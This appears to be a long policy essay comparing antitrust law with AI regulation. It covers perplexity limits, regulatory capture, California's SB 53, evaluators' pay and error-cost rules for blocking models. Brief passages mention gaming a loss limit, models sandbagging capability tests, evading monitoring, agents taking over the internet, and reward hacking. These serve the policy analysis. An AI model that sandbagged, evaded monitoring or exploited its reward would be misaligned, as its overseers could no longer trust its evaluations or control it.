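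The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the June draft would have required federal officials to recommend changes to the main definitions every year from 2028, and California has a similar requirement. But a recommendation doesn't change the law, so a threshold could stay out of date until legislators act. The EU can act faster, because the European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computation threshold without a new law.

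The DMA lets the Commission investigate whether services that don't meet the law's usual thresholds should still count as gatekeepers. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on this basis. This power makes the law harder to evade, but it brings back the slow, case-by-case inquiry that the thresholds were meant to avoid.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

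On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is a closer measure of what a model can do than training computation is, and a lower score is better. If a model always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

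Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models have losses below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 per cent to over 45 per cent. During this seemingly modest rise, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and new results in mathematics.

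Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a particular milestone. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

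Perplexity would have revealed a change that training computation alone might miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz quotes someone else at METR who thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computation because much of the recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently.

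Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. One problem is that loss measures only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewarded for success.

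凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Such mistakes matter more for a limit than for a threshold that only determines who is covered. A computation threshold that catches the wrong model makes its developer write some unnecessary reports, but a perplexity limit that does so stops the developer from building the model at all, while a competitor can still build a more dangerous one.

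Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose companies agree not to go below a loss of 0.80, and one has a model with a loss of 0.75. It changes the training so that the model has a loss of 10 on one piece of text in every hundred. The average loss is now 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.84. The model is within the limit, although it predicts the other 99 per cent of text as well as before.

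A limit could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and says faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also worries that companies could use the delay to find better training methods, then make up the lost time as soon as the limit rose.

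Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but these objections don't depend on trusting Anthropic. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining and is difficult to compare between companies. OpenAI's figures come from a small sample of its own code, and a model's score depends on its training data and on how it divides text into pieces. A common limit would need a common test, which companies would have to keep out of their training data. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score, so a limit of 0.75 might come too late to prevent cyberattacks and might also restrict harmless abilities.

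The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan would keep loss but also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a simple perplexity limit would be good, but worse than other ways of slowing AI development. They also think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a definite number.

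Kaplan's additional measures have their own weaknesses. A company could train a model to do badly on a capability test too, and a model might do badly on purpose. A rule against deliberately lowering a score would help only if someone outside the company could examine how it trained the model, because the score alone wouldn't show what the company had done.

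## Does a narrow harm standard prevent capture?

Companies that can influence who writes the law and who applies it don't need to manipulate a test score. In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. The usual explanation is that the people who gain from a bad rule care about it more than the people who lose. Suppose a rule costs 100 million shoppers $1 a year each and earns ten companies $10 million a year each. Hardly any shopper would give up an afternoon to save a dollar, but each company could spend millions defending the rule and still profit.

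### The case for a narrow standard

Defenders of the consumer welfare standard see its narrowness as protection against capture. If the law also protects small firms, local ownership and jobs, almost anyone who loses from competition can appeal to one of its goals. If only harm to buyers counts, they have to show that buyers are harmed too, which is hard when a rival is winning customers by charging less.

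Their main example is the Robinson–Patman Act, the 1936 law that limits suppliers' discounts to large chains. Suppose a soup maker charges a chain $1.00 a can and a corner shop $1.20. The soup maker can defend the discount by proving that the chain costs 20 cents a can less to supply, or that a competitor had offered the chain the same price. Otherwise it may have to end the discount, and the simplest way is to charge the chain more. Hovenkamp notes that the general counsel of a wholesale grocers' association drafted the bill. Wholesalers had their own reason to fear the chains, which often bought directly from manufacturers.

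Druggists had a similar success. They wanted manufacturers to be able to set minimum retail prices, so that larger shops couldn't undercut them. When the Supreme Court resisted, they turned to Congress, which let states permit the practice until 1975.

Laws like these are also hard to remove. Reformers recommended repealing or overhauling the Robinson–Patman Act at least four times between 1955 and 2005, according to *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022). The Act is still in force, but FTC complaints under it fell from an average of 19 a year between 1961 and 1980 to about one every three years over the next two decades.

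Members of Congress repeatedly protested against this neglect, so it isn't clear which side had captured the law. Small shops may have captured Congress in 1936, or large ones may have captured the FTC later. Hovenkamp answers that shoppers chose the chains. But people can shop where prices are lowest and still want the law to keep the corner shop open.

### Who wanted weaker enforcement?

Lancieri and colleagues argue that big business had a great deal of influence on antitrust after the 1970s. If they are right, the narrow standard did not keep interest groups out. They begin with how much enforcement had changed.

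| Justice Department antitrust cases | 1955–79 | 1980–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolisation, exclusion and vertical restraints, total | At least 221 | 22 |
| Against Fortune 500 companies, per year | 21 | 6 |
| Civil cases, per year | 31 | 16 |
| Criminal cases, per year | 21 | 61 |

The first row averages about nine cases a year in the earlier period and just over one a year in the later period. The department brought more cases overall after 1980, but more of them concerned price fixing by smaller companies.

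Lancieri and colleagues then looked for signs that voters had asked for this. No pollster had asked the public the same question about antitrust throughout the period, so the researchers used answers to different questions. In 1974, 60 per cent of Americans favoured heavier penalties for antitrust violations and 6 per cent opposed them. The share who thought that many of the largest companies should be broken up for the good of the country rose from 38 per cent in 1959 to 53 per cent in 1981.

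Politicians didn't campaign for weaker enforcement either. Presidents praised antitrust in their main speeches until about 1980 and then stopped mentioning it. The Republican platforms of 1992 and 1996, when the party lost to Bill Clinton, were the only presidential platforms since 1932 to criticise the antitrust laws, and both did so over health care.

The Senate's confirmation hearings for the officials who would run the antitrust agencies shrank from an average of 84 minutes under President Nixon to 26 under President Obama. Supreme Court nominees mostly praised the antitrust laws or avoided the subject. David Souter, for example, agreed in 1990 that preventing the consolidation of economic power was an important purpose of the Sherman Act, but as a justice he voted against enforcement in 20 of 23 antitrust cases.

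In December 1980 Richard Posner and Stigler sent Ronald Reagan's transition team a memo about "throttling back" on antitrust. They advised avoiding a public debate by using appointments and budget cuts, because going to Congress would mean "antagonizing politically influential constituencies". Lancieri and colleagues can't say whether the memo changed anything, but much of what followed matched its advice.

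### How strong is the case against big business?

Large companies certainly had a motive. Foreign competition was growing, their profits had fallen, and the government was trying to break up IBM and AT&T. In 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer, wrote a memo urging the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to fight for business interests in politics and the courts. Powell joined the Supreme Court a few months later and wrote the 1977 *Sylvania* opinion, which ended a per se ban.

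Companies also gained new means of influence. In 1974 trade unions had more than twice as many political committees as corporations did, but by 1985 corporations had more than four for each union committee. Outside groups filed 65 briefs in the 159 Supreme Court antitrust cases before 1976 and 431 in the next 99. Most of the later briefs that took a side opposed enforcement. After the mid-1970s, almost two-thirds of FTC commissioners and Justice Department antitrust chiefs left for large companies or for law firms that defend them. A partner at a top law firm earned about twice as much as the FTC's chair in the 1960s and about ten times as much by 2022.

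All this evidence is circumstantial, and Lancieri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that lobbying reduced antitrust enforcement. They infer influence partly from who gained, citing research that large companies' prices rose further above their costs. Some economists question how far market power has grown across the economy, as ProMarket's *Jonathan B. Baker* notes.

Some of the timing also fits their argument poorly. One study they cite dates the drop in the Justice Department's civil cases to 1972. That was a year after Powell's memo, but before corporate committees outnumbered union ones and before the Chamber set up its litigation centre in 1977. The briefs are also weak evidence of influence, since companies may have filed more of them because they had more to gain. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, was on the winning side in only six of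 its 11 antitrust cases.

### Three replies

Jonathan Baker, a law professor and former FTC chief economist, offers a different explanation. Baker thinks that in the 1940s big business reached an informal political settlement with consumers, workers, farmers and small firms to use antitrust to promote growth and share its benefits. The settlement survived the 1970s, but a centre-right coalition that was friendlier to large companies replaced the centre-left one that had been running it.

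Baker also doubts that companies could easily capture the antitrust agencies, because the agencies deal with every industry. Some of the evidence of capture has innocent explanations. If a company's shares rise when it lobbies before a merger, investors may be taking the lobbying as a sign that the company has had good legal advice. Economic research has also helped plaintiffs. Research on how popular software attracts more users supported the government's case against Microsoft, but courts should have ignored such research if business controlled the economics.

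Eleanor Fox, a law professor at New York University, accepts the main conclusion, writing that "the shrinking of antitrust was bought", but disputes much of the evidence for a hidden campaign. Fox argues that someone who tells a pollster that big companies have too much power may want tighter rules on political donations, not more antitrust cases. Fox also argues that most nominees did not deceive the Senate, since a judge who wants cartels prosecuted can honestly claim to support antitrust. Finally, Fox thinks vote counts don't show who led the change. Souter is the most hostile justice by that measure, but Fox gives the leading role to Antonin Scalia, who wrote the most persuasive opinions.

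Hovenkamp objects that small businesses and trade associations have influenced antitrust more visibly than large companies. Besides the grocers and druggists, he cites car dealers, who have persuaded some states to stop manufacturers such as Tesla from selling directly to drivers.

Posner answers that small firms have to join together to lobby, which is hard to do secretly, while a large company can lobby secretly on its own. Courts may discuss newer economic theories, but plaintiffs who rely on them hardly ever win. Posner also says that Baker, Fox and Hovenkamp all seem to accept that business largely drove the decline. That overstates the agreement, because Baker's main argument is that one interest group can't explain it.

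The evidence best supports a more limited claim, that judges and officials made most of the important changes with little public discussion and that the changes mostly suited large companies. It doesn't show that the narrow standard caused these changes. Congress could have cut the agencies' budgets whatever the law counted as harm, and the broader standard of the 1960s didn't prevent its own replacement. But the narrow standard didn't prevent the changes either. It makes it harder for a losing competitor to ask for protection, but it gives companies more reason to influence who has to prove harm and who supplies the evidence.

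### Teaching judges economics

When a legal test depends on economics, whoever teaches judges economics can affect how they apply the test. In 1976 the law professor Henry Manne started a two-week economics course for federal judges, with substantial funding from companies and pro-business foundations. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended. The course later moved to George Mason University, where most of the judges in Baye and Wright's study of antitrust appeals had trained.

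Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested whether the course changed judges' decisions by comparing each judge's rulings before and after attending, allowing for changes over time in the same court. The comparison is fairly convincing for two reasons. The course was usually full and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the organisers couldn't pick sympathetic ones. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so trained judges didn't simply get different kinds of cases.

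After the course, judges used more economic language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often, especially on labour and the environment. They also became more likely to send criminals to prison. The companies had no obvious interest in longer sentences, which suggests that the judges were applying an idea they had learned, that harsher penalties deter crime, rather than favouring the companies.

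The evidence on antitrust itself is weaker. In 2022 Ash and colleagues reported that trained judges also favoured laxer antitrust enforcement, but that result isn't in the summary of the version they published in 2026. Lancieri and colleagues called the earlier estimates imprecise and noted that a study of trial judges hadn't confirmed them.

The lecturers included Paul Samuelson, a liberal, as well as Milton Friedman. But George Priest, who often taught in the course, recalled that the liberals were given topics where their politics hardly mattered. Judges who learn statistics may well decide cases better, but they could also learn one side's assumptions along with the statistics, even if everyone acts honestly.

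### Choosing an expert

The choice of expert witnesses can bias a case in a similar way. Suppose nine honest economists study a merger and predict price rises of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 per cent. Their average is 3 per cent, but the merging companies can hire the one who predicted 1 per cent. That economist testifies honestly, but the judge gets a misleading picture of what economists think.

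The government can hire its own expert, as it did in *AT&T*, so the judge usually hears two views. But the two sides don't always have equal resources. Some professors charge companies more than $1,000 an hour for this work. The FTC's economics bureau lost about 115 staff in the 1980s, just as courts began to expect more economic evidence. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, but seldom do.

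A narrow standard makes capture easier in one respect. If a case depends on a single number, such as the predicted price rise, a company knows which number its expert needs to lower. Judges who considered ten vague goals would be harder to influence with one study, but they would also have more room to decide as they liked.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's frontier AI law shows that a definition of harm can change while companies lobby over it. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, used the term "critical harm". Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the new bill as of July 2025, and the committee described the final version in September.

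| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | Over 100 | Over 50 |
| Property damage | $500 million | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
| Several linked events | A series of cyberattacks could count | Covered, if part of one "scheme, or course of conduct" | Single incident only |
| Cyberattacks | Model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions | Model attacks or assists | Model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
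| Harms not on the list | Covered if of comparable severity | Not covered | Not covered |
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Not banned | Not banned |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

The July version of SB 53 would have covered two cases that the final law leaves out, a model that helps a human hacker and a fraud made up of many small thefts. It would also have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. Legislators removed all three provisions within two months.

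In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill's authors had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had said they would oppose it unless it changed. The record shows that opposition influenced the bill, but the committee doesn't say who asked for which amendment, so we can't tell which company got what it wanted.

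Two of the changes don't fit a simple story of capture. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50, which broadened the definition. The business groups also complained that the bill ignored small developers, who could build dangerous models too, but the final version exempted more developers from the strictest duties by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

We can learn more by comparing the amendments with independent advice. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models. They recommended transparency, so lobbying isn't the only possible explanation for the move away from SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. But they also stressed independent evaluation, and the final bill dropped the audits. It also removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a serious danger has less protection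 than an employee. Lobbying is a better explanation where a bill moved away from the experts' advice and became easier on the companies.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and said the law would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. That is a good reason to think they could comply, but also a reason to suspect the law would change little. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety work. Requiring companies to keep their existing practices could prevent that, even if it improves nothing at first.

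### Federal bills and evaluators' pay

Companies are also trying to influence federal law. Anthropic circulated its draft bill confidentially in Congress before Politico published it. Companies and investors are spending on elections too. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with over $100 million and favours lighter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The AI industry is therefore divided, and companies with different aims have reason to expose each other's lobbying.

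Anthropic's draft already defined harm narrowly, and much of the argument was about who would supply the evidence. Stanciuc reports that the draft let an AI company pay the independent evaluators who check its models, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

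The payment rule would stop a company from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but the evaluator would still have an interest in being hired again. Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million per model, whatever it finds, and the company releases four models a year. If the company switches to another evaluator after a critical report, the first evaluator loses $8 million a year.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way round this problem. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several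 things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund mattered. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model could escape human control. But evaluators chosen and paid by AI developers would face the same temptation as the factory auditors.

### How a broad standard can fail

A vague definition of harm is also dangerous, because it gives officials a respectable reason for almost anything they want to do. Baker describes how President Johnson delayed the review of a bank merger until a newspaper publisher, who also ran one of the banks, agreed to reverse the paper's editorial opposition to Johnson. President Nixon threatened three television networks with antitrust suits to get better coverage.

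Both cases date from the period when antitrust had several goals, but a narrow standard wouldn't necessarily have stopped either president. Neither had to prove harm in court, because Johnson needed only a delay and Nixon only a threat. A narrow standard helps more once a company can get its case before a judge. In AI law, an official who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election might describe them as damage to "society as a whole", a phrase in the EU's definition of systemic risk, but would find it much harder to describe them as a risk of 50 deaths.

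Competitors can also use broad terms against each other. A company that sells access to its models could argue that any model people can download is unsafe, because nobody can withdraw it later. The argument may be correct, but acting on it would also remove cheaper competitors. Regulators therefore have to judge the evidence for the argument, not just the company's motive.

Established companies may even welcome expensive duties. If complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.025 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion, but 12.5 per cent for a start-up with $40 million. A narrow definition of harm doesn't prevent the start-up's disadvantage, because the cost comes from the paperwork and testing the law requires. California's revenue threshold does reduce that disadvantage, but it also means lighter duties for a small company with a dangerous model.

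### Which safeguards help?

Publishing methods helps most against biased evidence. If a company has to publish how it tested a model, other researchers can repeat the test or criticise its assumptions. Some tests for biological weapons are too dangerous to publish, but government scientists could still examine them. The law should also make companies disclose every evaluation they commission. Otherwise a company could commission nine and publish only the most favourable, as in the example of the nine economists.

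Independent funding reduces the pressure on evaluators and agencies. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose who evaluates each model. But legislators can undermine such a scheme by cutting other funding. In 1989 Congress introduced merger review fees to make the antitrust agencies less vulnerable to budget cuts, then reduced their ordinary funding. By the early 2000s the fees covered the Antitrust Division's whole budget. A fund for AI evaluation would need a rule against using it to replace existing funding.

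Written reasons that a court can review are the best protection against officials who abuse a broad standard. The FRONTIER Act would require them for a final order against a model, though not in time to prevent a short suspension. Written reasons protect much less against neglect, because American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act. Most of what Lancieri and colleagues describe was such neglect, including cases that officials never brought. The law could at least require an AI regulator to publish its reasons when it decides not to act on an evaluator's warning.

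None of these safeguards applies while legislators are still writing the definition of harm. At that stage, the public needs to see the drafts and know who asked for each change. Within four days of Politico publishing Anthropic's bill, the company had promised to rewrite the clause overriding state laws. California published each version of SB 53, so anyone can see that "course of conduct" was removed, but the versions don't show who wanted it removed.

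## Does the case for caution in antitrust carry over to AI?

Whatever harm a law names, officials will sometimes stop something harmless or allow something dangerous. In antitrust, the most influential argument about which mistake is worse comes from Frank Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1985; first published 1984). Easterbrook thought courts should worry more about banning harmless conduct.

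If a court bans a useful way of selling televisions, every manufacturer has to obey the precedent until a court or Congress overturns it, and the benefits "may be lost for good", as Easterbrook put it. If the court instead wrongly allows a monopoly, the monopolist's high prices attract new competitors, who eventually bring prices down without further court action. Courts should therefore allow conduct when they are unsure whether it is harmful.

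Easterbrook was applying a more general method, which favors the rule with the smallest total loss from wrongful prohibitions, wrongful permissions and the expense of running the legal system. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, traces the method to Richard Posner's work in the 1970s and a 1979 article on predatory pricing by Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick. The total includes the rule's effect on people who never go to court. Baker gives the example of a very harsh penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Courts would make no mistakes because nobody would park there, but the penalty would also deter a doctor hurrying to save a life.

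Which side the method favours depends on the figures used. The Global Antitrust Institute's *The Consumer Welfare Standard in Antitrust Law* (2018) uses it to argue that courts should presume harm when a type of conduct usually hurts consumers, and presume no harm when it usually helps them or makes no difference.

### When should a regulator block a model?

The same method gives a simple rule for AI. Let p be the probability that a model will cause a disaster if its developer releases it now, H the cost of the disaster, and D the cost of delaying a model that turns out to be safe. Releasing the model has an expected cost of pH, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. The regulator should therefore block the model when

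pH > (1 − p)D, or equivalently p > D/(D + H).

If D is $200 million and H is $2 billion, the threshold is about 9 per cent. If H is $200 billion, it is about 0.1 per cent. A model with a 3 per cent chance of causing the disaster should therefore go ahead in the first case but not in the second.

The rule assumes that blocking prevents the harm, but officials might not find the fault during the delay, or a competitor might release an equally dangerous model. If blocking prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, H/10 replaces H in the formula. The cost of the measure matters just as much, as the table shows.

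| Measure | Threshold if H is $2 billion | Threshold if H is $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Block costing $200 million that prevents all the harm | 9% | 0.1% |
| Block costing $200 million that prevents a tenth of the harm | 50% | 1% |
| Narrower restriction costing $10 million that prevents all the harm | 0.5% | 0.005% |

A narrower restriction might stop anonymous users from getting help with certain biology experiments while leaving the rest of the model available. Stout (2026) argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that the hard question is where a risk arises and whether a proposed rule targets that point. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules that prevent deployment, which need careful cost-benefit analysis, from a duty to register large models, which has little downside. Registration doesn't prevent harm by itself, but officials can use it to identify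 which models to examine.

### What if the regulator has the probability wrong?

The rule also treats p as known, although estimates for rare disasters depend heavily on judgement. Suppose the true chance of a $200 billion disaster is 0.05 per cent, but the regulator thinks it is 0.5 per cent. It blocks a model it should have allowed, at an expected cost of about $100 million. If the true chance is 0.5 per cent and the regulator thinks it is 0.05 per cent, it allows a model it should have blocked, at an expected cost of about $800 million. Overestimating the risk usually costs less than underestimating it when the possible damage is far larger than the cost of delay.

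But a regulator that routinely exaggerates risk will delay model after model. The formula also favors whoever imagines the worst disaster. If someone describes a $200 trillion catastrophe, the threshold falls to one in a million, and hardly anyone can prove that a risk is smaller than that. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses what happens if a regulator or insurer dramatically overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe.

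Better safety tests would help more than better calculations. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A flagged model then has about an 8.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a model that passes has about a 0.11 per cent chance. If the possible disaster would cost $2 billion, the regulator should allow even a flagged model. If it would cost $200 billion, the regulator should block even a model that passed, so the test makes no difference in either case. A test that flagged 99 per cent of dangerous models and 1 per cent of safe ones would raise the chance for a flagged model to 50 per cent and cut the chance for a model that passed to 0.01 per cent. In both cases, the regulator should then block flagged models and allow those that passed.

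*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses a more general version of this model. The weaker the evidence, the more the decision depends on how bad people assumed harm or delay would be. If people stop trusting the science altogether, some will want to allow everything and others will want to shut everything down. Demanding proof that a technology will do no harm amounts to treating harm as infinitely bad, and refusing ever to hold back innovation treats delay the same way.

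Kaivanto also doubts that anyone can work out the costs for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses and misuses. The formula is therefore more useful for finding out why two people disagree about blocking a model than for deciding whether to block it.

### Do monopolies really erode?

Baker accepts the method but rejects Easterbrook's premise. General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox eventually lost their dominant positions, but such positions generally lasted for decades. Baker also cites a study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, even though enforcers had cut 80 per cent of them short.

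Bad precedents don't necessarily last longer. Baker cites two that the Supreme Court abandoned after seven and ten years. One of them, *Appalachian Coals* (1933), had wrongly allowed coal producers to sell through a joint agency, so only the other shows how long a wrongful ban lasts. The per se ban on minimum resale prices, which Easterbrook's supporters consider a mistake, lasted from 1911 to 2007. Baker replies that courts and Congress had softened it long before then. From 1919, for example, a manufacturer could announce its prices in advance and refuse to supply shops that ignored them.

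A ruling that wrongly allows a practice can become a precedent too. For about a decade, several appeals courts allowed brand-name drug makers to pay would-be competitors to stay out of the market. The FTC estimated that these payments cost consumers $3.5 billion a year. New competitors couldn't correct the courts' mistake, because they were the ones being paid to stay out.

Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, adds that economists were already abandoning Easterbrook's view of markets when Easterbrook wrote, and that later evidence increasingly suggests American merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s. He also says the argument survives mainly because companies profit from weak enforcement. That may be true, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Easterbrook's premise seems reasonable for markets that new companies can enter easily, but those are also the markets where antitrust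 is least needed.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

With AI, wrongly allowing a model is often the permanent mistake. If a model helps somebody release a virus, no competitor can undo the deaths, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A wrongful block can be much shorter. The FRONTIER Act's orders last 90 days, although officials could renew them.

Many other AI harms are easier to correct. A bank whose software wrongly rejects loan applicants can fix the software and compensate the applicants. For harms like these, Easterbrook's advice to allow conduct when in doubt makes more sense, provided somebody is checking for mistakes.

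When a decision is irreversible, waiting can be best even if going ahead looks worthwhile. Kaivanto cites a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about developing wild land. Suppose building would bring in $10 million, but the land is equally likely to be worth $15 million or nothing as wilderness. Building now has an expected gain of $2.5 million. Waiting a year costs $1 million but reveals the land's value, so the owner can build only if the wilderness is worthless. That raises the expected gain to $4 million.

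Waiting helps here only because the owner learns something. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no probability, but if a delay costs $200 million, a roughly one in 1,000 chance of damage on that scale would justify blocking a model.

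Delay can do permanent harm as well. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a new model would speed up medical research, some patients will die during a needless delay. Officials may also keep renewing a block for too long, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but may never hear about a cure that came late.

### Who gets ahead during a delay?

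Easterbrook argues that new competitors correct the court's mistake, but in AI they can make a regulator's mistake worse. If the regulator delays a careful developer, a less careful one may take the lead.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A three-month block on one American company could therefore put a rival in the lead, and a year-long block on all American companies could put China in the lead. If the new leader is less careful, blocking could increase the total risk, and then no value of p would justify it. Applying the same rule to every developer solves this problem within a country, but not between countries.

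In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concludes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, though companies should slow down. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws a different conclusion from the same short leads. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States should pause and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, it should continue as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei has a commercial interest in continuing, but the danger of a careless rival is real regardless, and Lifland accounts for it in the fallback plan.

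Amodei also objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build and test their models. A blocking rule can therefore reduce p as well as respond to it. If a delay would cost a company $200 million, the company has a reason to spend almost that much on safeguards that would bring its model below the threshold. This incentive works only if officials can tell careful developers from careless ones. Baker notes that wrongful penalties can weaken deterrence, because companies gain less from obeying the law.

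### Less experience and less time

Antitrust judges can compare a merger with decades of earlier ones, but an AI regulator has only a few earlier models for comparison, all of them probably less capable. Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster. Economists can still learn from a hospital merger ten years later, while advances in AI agents made one 2026 study of hacking outdated within weeks of its publication. A regulator that waited for evidence as good as antitrust's would usually be studying models that people had stopped using.

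The size of the possible harm differs too. A market's total sales roughly limit what a merger can cost customers, but an AI disaster has no such limit and could hurt people who never used the product.

Companies hold much of the evidence in both fields. But a merged company's customers at least know what they pay, while outsiders may never learn that an AI model misbehaved. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, perhaps partly because the scope of the reporting duty was unclear.

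Amodei's answer is to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors have, and Anthropic has begun doing this. Lifland supports the idea but expects decisions to block models to remain disputed judgement calls. Lifland would still give the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

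### Is a narrow harm standard like a badly chosen reward?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system can succeed at the wrong thing if its designers reward it for a badly chosen score. A video app that maximises viewing time, for instance, may keep people watching things they don't value. Some critics of the consumer welfare standard see a similar problem in antitrust, where companies can keep prices low while gaining power in other ways.

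Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) discuss the two problems together in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* but connect them only loosely. They link antitrust mainly to the danger that a company's AI system will take control of something the public depends on, and they link systems that exploit their scores to liability law. In their main antitrust example, a self-driving car company manages traffic across a whole city. Its passengers might get cheaper and faster journeys while everyone else sits in traffic, and a test that considered only the company's customers would miss that harm.

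As the comparison suggests, a measurable stand-in can leave gaps for a powerful company to exploit. Amazon's diaper discounts, for example, looked good when judged by price, but they pressured a rival to sell itself. But the law only limits how companies pursue profit, whereas an AI system in training pursues its score. Judges can also consider a law's purpose, as they did when they protected authors from a publishing merger. And an objective is badly chosen only if people agree on a better one. Bork thought preventing harm to consumers was the purpose of antitrust law, not a stand-in for something else.

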